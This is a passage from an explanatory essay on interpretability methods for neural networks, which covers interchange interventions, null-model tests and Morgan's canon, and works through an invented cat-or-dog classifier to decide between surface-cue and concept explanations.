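| The whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

A fall of more than 100% means that GPT-2 scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Swapping the whole block slightly increased the right name's lead, so it is suspicious that swapping one direction within the block reduced it so much. The direction in the residual stream passed this comparison. Lepori and colleagues later limited their searches to the residual stream to reduce the risk.

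Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed these conclusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard a 4% success rate as a failed search, not a misleading discovery, and point to scores of about 85% in their own work. They add that a preference can fall by half without changing any answers, for example when the model gave both answers almost equal probability to begin with. But here GPT-2 initially gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A 47% fall would reduce that to roughly 6 or 7 times, which is a substantial effect for one direction.

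They also argue that testing a direction by removing its ineffective part can reject a genuine one. When they applied this test to the third unit of the small network, without rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling, which is closer to 5. With rescaling, both directions give 5. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because a change of coordinates makes the directions exchange roles. The comparison with swapping the whole block does not depend on that example and is the stronger evidence.

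Wu and colleagues have a better objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

The broader problem is that a swap can produce activations that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$, taking one coordinate from each of two points in it can produce a point as far as $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, moved activations away from their natural range.

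Grant and colleagues consider such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. They added a term to the search that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. They describe this method as a first step, since staying closer to natural activations makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule it out.

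### Redundant pathways

An intervention can also miss a real dependence. If a network can recognise a cat from either its fur or its ears, erasing the fur direction may leave the answer unchanged, just as smoothing the fur in the photograph may. Some components also act as backups. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others in which normally inactive parts of a language model took over when the researchers disabled another part.

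Information spread over several components causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues looked for name-position information in the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, which move information between words. Swapping a direction in any single head never produced the predicted answer. Swapping one in the two most important heads together produced it less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's combined attention output. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them mattered. Researchers therefore need to change components in groups before deciding that a network does not use a cue.

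### Tracing circuits in vision-language models

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together produce a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They replaced some of its processing blocks with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a block's output from its input. They then calculated how much each learned feature contributed to later ones, and people sorted the features into groups.

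In one experiment, researchers gave a model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the features they had labelled as the appearance of Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to ones related to Earth. This shows that the answer depended on the features, but it doesn't show that the features represent planets. Features for a reddish disc and a bluish one could have had the same effect. Testing the features on greyscale pictures of both planets would help to distinguish these explanations.

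Some other findings suggest that visual resemblance still matters in the model's high layers. Features there responded similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers, and features that combined appearance with meaning emerged only around layer 20 of 34. But when the model miscounted a hand with six fingers, it relied too much on the usual properties of a category. Features for an ordinary hand strongly activated "five" and outweighed the visual evidence.

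The evidence is still limited. Yang and colleagues studied one model, judged the effects of interventions by inspection, and ran them on a version with transcoders, which only approximates the original. They often found many nearly identical visual features, so suppressing one might have little effect.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared how three models handle the same task in pictures and in text, such as counting objects in an image or words in a list. For each version, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. The two circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were largely interchangeable between the circuits, but the parts that processed the picture or the list were not. The low overlap may partly reflect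 redundancy, since if a model has several adequate circuits, the search could find a different one each time.

Separate vision networks can also share many features. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues report in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* that a few hundred features shared by two large networks were enough to preserve 89% to 98% of the accuracy of their full circuits. They could also transfer a category from one network to the other without further training. But two networks that both recognised rabbits by their fur would share features too, so the overlap does not show whether they use the concept of a rabbit.

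## When to accept the simpler explanation

Either a surface cue or a concept could often explain what a network does. Psychologists who study animals have faced the same choice for more than a century. Their rules for choosing apply fairly directly to networks, and so do the objections to those rules.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. He could do this when strangers asked the questions and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which seemed to rule out a trick.

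The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse Hans under different conditions. Hans was nearly always right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened slightly when the taps reached the right number. When he made these movements on purpose, Hans started and stopped tapping to match. Hans failed without the cue and followed it even when it no longer indicated the right answer. These results are much stronger evidence that he relied on the cue than showing only that it could explain his success.

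In 1894, the British scientist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule that psychologists now call *Morgan's canon*, which says not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. He had first lifted it by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, so his success did not show that he understood latches. The equivalent rule for neural networks is not to credit one with the concept "cat" if a response to fur explains its answers.

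Curry points out in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that people often misread Morgan's canon as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by mental states. Morgan meant only that researchers should not accept such explanations by default.

### The case for starting with the simpler account

Researchers already know that networks learn surface cues. In the experiments with planted cues, networks often used an easy cue and ignored harder ones that were just as reliable. An explanation that relies on a known ability needs less evidence than one that assumes a new ability. Preferring the simpler explanation also counters people's tendency to assume that anything that gives the right answer thinks as they do. A surface explanation is also easier to refute, because it usually predicts particular mistakes.

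In terms of probability, a default is a starting point that evidence can outweigh:

$$\frac{P(\text{fur} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{fur})}{P(\text{concept})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{fur})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{concept})}$$

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a network relies on fur rather than on a concept of the animal. High accuracy on ordinary photographs is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds at about 4 to 1. A result that is ten times as likely if the network relies on the concept changes the odds to 4 to 10, which makes the concept the more likely explanation.

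### The case against

Preferring the simpler explanation by default can do harm if researchers do so only for machines. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) warns against *anthropofabulation*, judging animals or machines by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. In some comparisons, for example, researchers tested children on a familiar adult's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas.

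Buckner sees the same bias in the complaint that networks need far more examples than children do. He argues that ten minutes with a new toy could give a child tens of thousands of examples rather than one, if each new view and each later replay in memory is counted. At the ten to twelve images a second that Buckner cites, the views account for only 6,000 to 7,200 of these. The rest would have to come from replay, and how often the brain replays the views is much harder to measure.

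Buckner keeps Morgan's canon but pairs it with David Hume's principle that the same behaviour should be explained in the same way in people and animals. People use surface cues too. If people glancing at a coiled rope call it a snake, the same mistake by a network is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept of a snake.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but their clumsiness hides what they know, since they look longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some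 words and short phrases but never the grammar.

To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. Networks have to choose one of their labels even for patterns of visual noise, which some confidently label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In another study, people's accuracy on cropped pictures fell sharply below a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy also fell sharply.

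Firestone also cites shape bias, because convolutional networks favoured shape after training on images with randomised textures. This example is less convincing than the one about babies and gravity, because the babies were tested without any retraining. Retraining changes a network, so the result shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, not that the original network had a hidden ability to do so. Lonnqvist and colleagues came closer to testing for a hidden ability when they trained new classifiers on unchanged activations, but the better scores show only that the information could be decoded from those activations.

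Even a failure on a fair test may apply only to the networks tested. Firestone describes nine convolutional networks that scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and treats this as a deep difference between the networks and people. Lepori and colleagues later trained CLIP's image encoder to make a similar judgement.

*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) argues that researchers who study language models accept that a model can perform well without competence, but rarely consider that it might perform badly despite having it. The paper quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice on such biases: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". That seems right, but experiments can also mislead if the method would have found an explanation in anything.

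### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise, a 5% threshold will pick out about 50 of them.

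*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations even when the mechanism they describe is absent. It recommends running each method on a *null model*, a system known to lack that mechanism. This is usually a network with the same architecture but random weights, and several kinds of method have produced plausible explanations of such networks.

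In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods of making heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps after the weights became random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. For some other methods, a bird was still visible in the random network's map, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

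The choice of pictures affects this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. When a photograph contains one bird and little else, a good map and an edge detector may both outline the bird. A null model is therefore most useful with pictures for which the competing explanations would lead to different maps.

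In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. They scored how well a written description of each feature predicted where that feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

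Features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. This is plausible, because a random network can pass on which word it received without having learned anything. A feature for the word "wait" is easy to describe, so a high score for its description is weak evidence that the feature represents more than a surface cue.

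Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. When they allowed much more flexible transformations of the activation space, not only rotations, swaps in random language models gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even though those models could not do the task, which was to complete a sentence with the right name.

The transformation can perform a computation that the network does not. If the activations still contain all the information in the sentence, a flexible enough transformation can compute the order of the names and store the result in one place. After the swap, it can convert that result into activations that happen to produce the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a transformation exists for any network and any algorithm for its task, under certain assumptions. One is that the network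 can already do the task, so the result for random models comes from experiment, not the proof. The proof also does not guarantee that anyone could learn the transformation from limited data.

Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. This makes them better evidence, provided that networks store the relevant information along straight directions.

### Comparing a result with random networks

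*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Let $T$ be the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ null models, gets the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as large as } T}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real network among the draws. If the real network were no different from the 20 null models, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score.

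With 20 null models ($B = 20$), $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048, if no null score is as high as $T$, and $2/21$, or about 0.095, if one is. A result therefore passes the usual 5% threshold only if $T$ is higher than all 20 null scores. With 100 null models, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01.

A researcher who tries several layers and reports the best one needs more null models. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving $0.05/12 = 1/240$. Meeting that threshold requires at least 239 null models, so twenty are not enough.

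*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

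The other layers can still contain the information. "Awful" and "superb" produce different activations even after passing through random layers, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A probe's success there is therefore not evidence that training produced the information.

For place names, the experiment used a less drastic null, which kept a language model's learned word representations and randomised the layers after them. A probe on the word representations already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%. A probe on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than that, so training those layers made a difference.

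Other nulls keep other parts of the original, so beating each one rules out a different explanation:

| Null model | What a result that beats it rules out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The inputs and architecture are enough |
| Word representations kept, later layers random | The word representations are enough |
| One block of layers random | What that block learned makes no difference |
| Partly trained network | Early training is enough |
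| Activations randomly rotated | Any directions would do as well as the chosen neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The method finds a pattern whatever the labels are |

Randomly rotating the activations can test a claim about individual neurons, but not an ordinary linear probe, which can adjust its weights to the rotation and do just as well.

None of these nulls separates a surface cue from a concept. A network that has learned only about fur should still easily beat an untrained one. A better null is a trained network that can use only the cue, such as one that sees only patches of fur. If the same analysis finds an equally good "cat" direction in that network, the direction in the original network is not evidence of anything beyond fur.

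### What counts as simpler

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to describe it, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has 1,000 features and describes an activation with five of them, while another has a million features and uses four. The second description uses fewer features but needs more bits, about 80 compared with 50, because picking one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10. These totals ignore the bits needed to record how active each feature is.

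Morgan's word "lower" suggests another measure, by which a cue is simpler if it is nearer the input. By this measure, fur is simpler than an ear, and an ear is simpler than a cat. But a complete surface account of an accurate classifier might need dozens of cues and a rule for combining them. "It recognises cats" is much shorter, but it leaves out how the network recognises them, so comparing the lengths of the two accounts is misleading.

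Biologists also have trouble deciding which explanation is simpler. Assuming that chimpanzees reason about causes as people do may require fewer evolutionary changes, because the two species are closely related, but it credits chimpanzees with more mental processes. Morgan himself wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others include fitting the existing evidence, predicting new evidence and explaining several results together. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to an explanation $E$ would increase

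$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. This discourages researchers from saving a failing account by adding exceptions. Suppose an exception takes 10 bits to describe, and for each picture it covers, it raises the probability that the account gives to the network's actual answer from 10% to 90%. That improves the fit by $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits a picture. An exception for one picture costs more than it gains, but one that covers 20 pictures gains about 63 bits and is worth having.

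The calculation depends on how the researcher measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure for explanations of networks is an open question.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model's behaviour on the same task. Both explanations appeared valid. Statisticians call a problem *non-identifiable* when collecting more of the same evidence cannot narrow the possible answers to one.

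*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which is easier to follow with fur and ears. Let $X$ be 1 if a picture shows a cat and 0 if it does not. One part of the network, $A$, detects fur, and another, $B$, detects ears. Both are always right, and the network answers "cat" if either is active:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

| Explanation | Ordinary pictures | Fur detector switched on, no cat | Ear detector switched on, no cat |
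|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only fur | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Uses only ears | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Uses either | Fits | Fits | Fits |

All three explanations fit the network's answers on ordinary pictures perfectly. Choosing the simplest would rule out the correct one, that either fur or ears is enough, because it has two parts and the others have one each. It would also leave a tie between fur and ears, because their detectors play identical roles in the network. Switching on each detector separately reveals the correct explanation, because the network answers "cat" both times.

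Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of choosing one. It accepts simplicity as a reasonable way to narrow the options, but cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers selected for both accuracy and small size.

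### Criteria for preferring a surface cue

No single study proposes the following criteria as a set. They are a synthesis of tests that different researchers have used. A surface cue is the better explanation of a network's outputs to the extent that:

1. The cue alone reproduces the outputs, including the errors.
2. The output follows the cue when the cue and the concept point to different answers.
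3. Removing the cue changes the output more than removing a comparable amount of another cue does.
4. The evidence for the cue is stronger than the same analysis finds in a suitable null model.
5. The cue predicts the network's answers to new cases better than the concept does.

Errors matter in the first criterion because any two accurate systems will mostly agree. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. With only two possible labels, they will give the same answer on 82% of pictures, even if they use entirely different cues.

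Cues can compensate for one another, so researchers who find only a small effect under the third criterion should also remove several cues at once. For the fifth criterion, they need to write down both predictions before seeing the answers, or they may adjust the account they favour to fit them.

### The criteria applied to an invented classifier

Suppose a network correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs as cats or dogs. A researcher suspects that it relies on fur texture. To get exact predictions from this idea, she trains a fur model, a second network that receives only small patches of fur.

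The fur model also labels 900 pictures correctly, and both networks are wrong on the same 80 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about ten. The fur model therefore gives the same answer as the network on 960 pictures. The concept account predicts the correct label every time, so it matches the network on 900.

Next, the researcher edits 200 new pictures, putting dog fur on 100 cats and cat fur on 100 dogs, and leaves the backgrounds unchanged. The network's answer matches the fur in 150 pictures and the animal in 50. She then smooths the fur in ordinary photographs, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. When she instead distorts the ears and faces until they are as hard to recognise on their own as the smoothed fur, accuracy falls only to 84%.

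The editing might have damaged the animals' shapes so badly that any network would classify them by fur. To check, she trains 20 null models with the same architecture on pictures whose fur does not predict the label. Each null model's answers match the fur on at most 95 of the 200 edited pictures, compared with 150 for the network being tested, so $p$ is $1/21$.

The fur account has predicted the network's labels well so far, but it fails on new cases. The researcher collects 100 pictures of hairless sphynx cats. The fur model labels 80 of them "dog", but the network labels 70 of them "cat". The concept account correctly predicts those 70 labels, while the fur model can match the network on at most 50 pictures.

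Perhaps the network also uses ears. When she covers the sphynxes' ears, the number it labels "cat" falls from 70 to 25. When she covers an equal area elsewhere, the number is 66. This supports the new explanation, but she thought of it only after seeing the sphynx results, so it needs to be tested with a new prediction.

A researcher tests the network on 100 pictures of basenjis, which are short-haired dogs with pointed ears. A model that uses only fur and ears labels 65 of them "cat". The network labels 60 "cat" and agrees with the model on 85. The concept account, which predicts that the network will label every picture "dog", is right about only 40. Fur and ears together explain this network better than fur alone or the concept does.

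The researcher should also show the basenjis to people, just as briefly and with the same two labels. If most people also answered "cat", the network's mistake would not show that it lacks a concept people have.

Suppose a different network labels 92 of the sphynxes "cat", or 90 when their ears are covered, but only five of the basenjis. The fur-and-ears account fails for this network, but that does not establish the concept account, because the network might be using muzzles or whiskers.

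The concept explanation has to pass the same tests. The network's errors should mostly be on pictures that people also find difficult. It should still identify the animal correctly when the fur, ears, muzzle or whiskers look like another animal's, or when any one of these cues is removed. Networks that can use only these cues should do clearly worse on the same pictures, and the concept explanation should predict the network's answers to new pictures better than the best surface explanation does. If the two explanations still make the same predictions, the researcher has to find pictures on which their predictions differ before she can choose between them.
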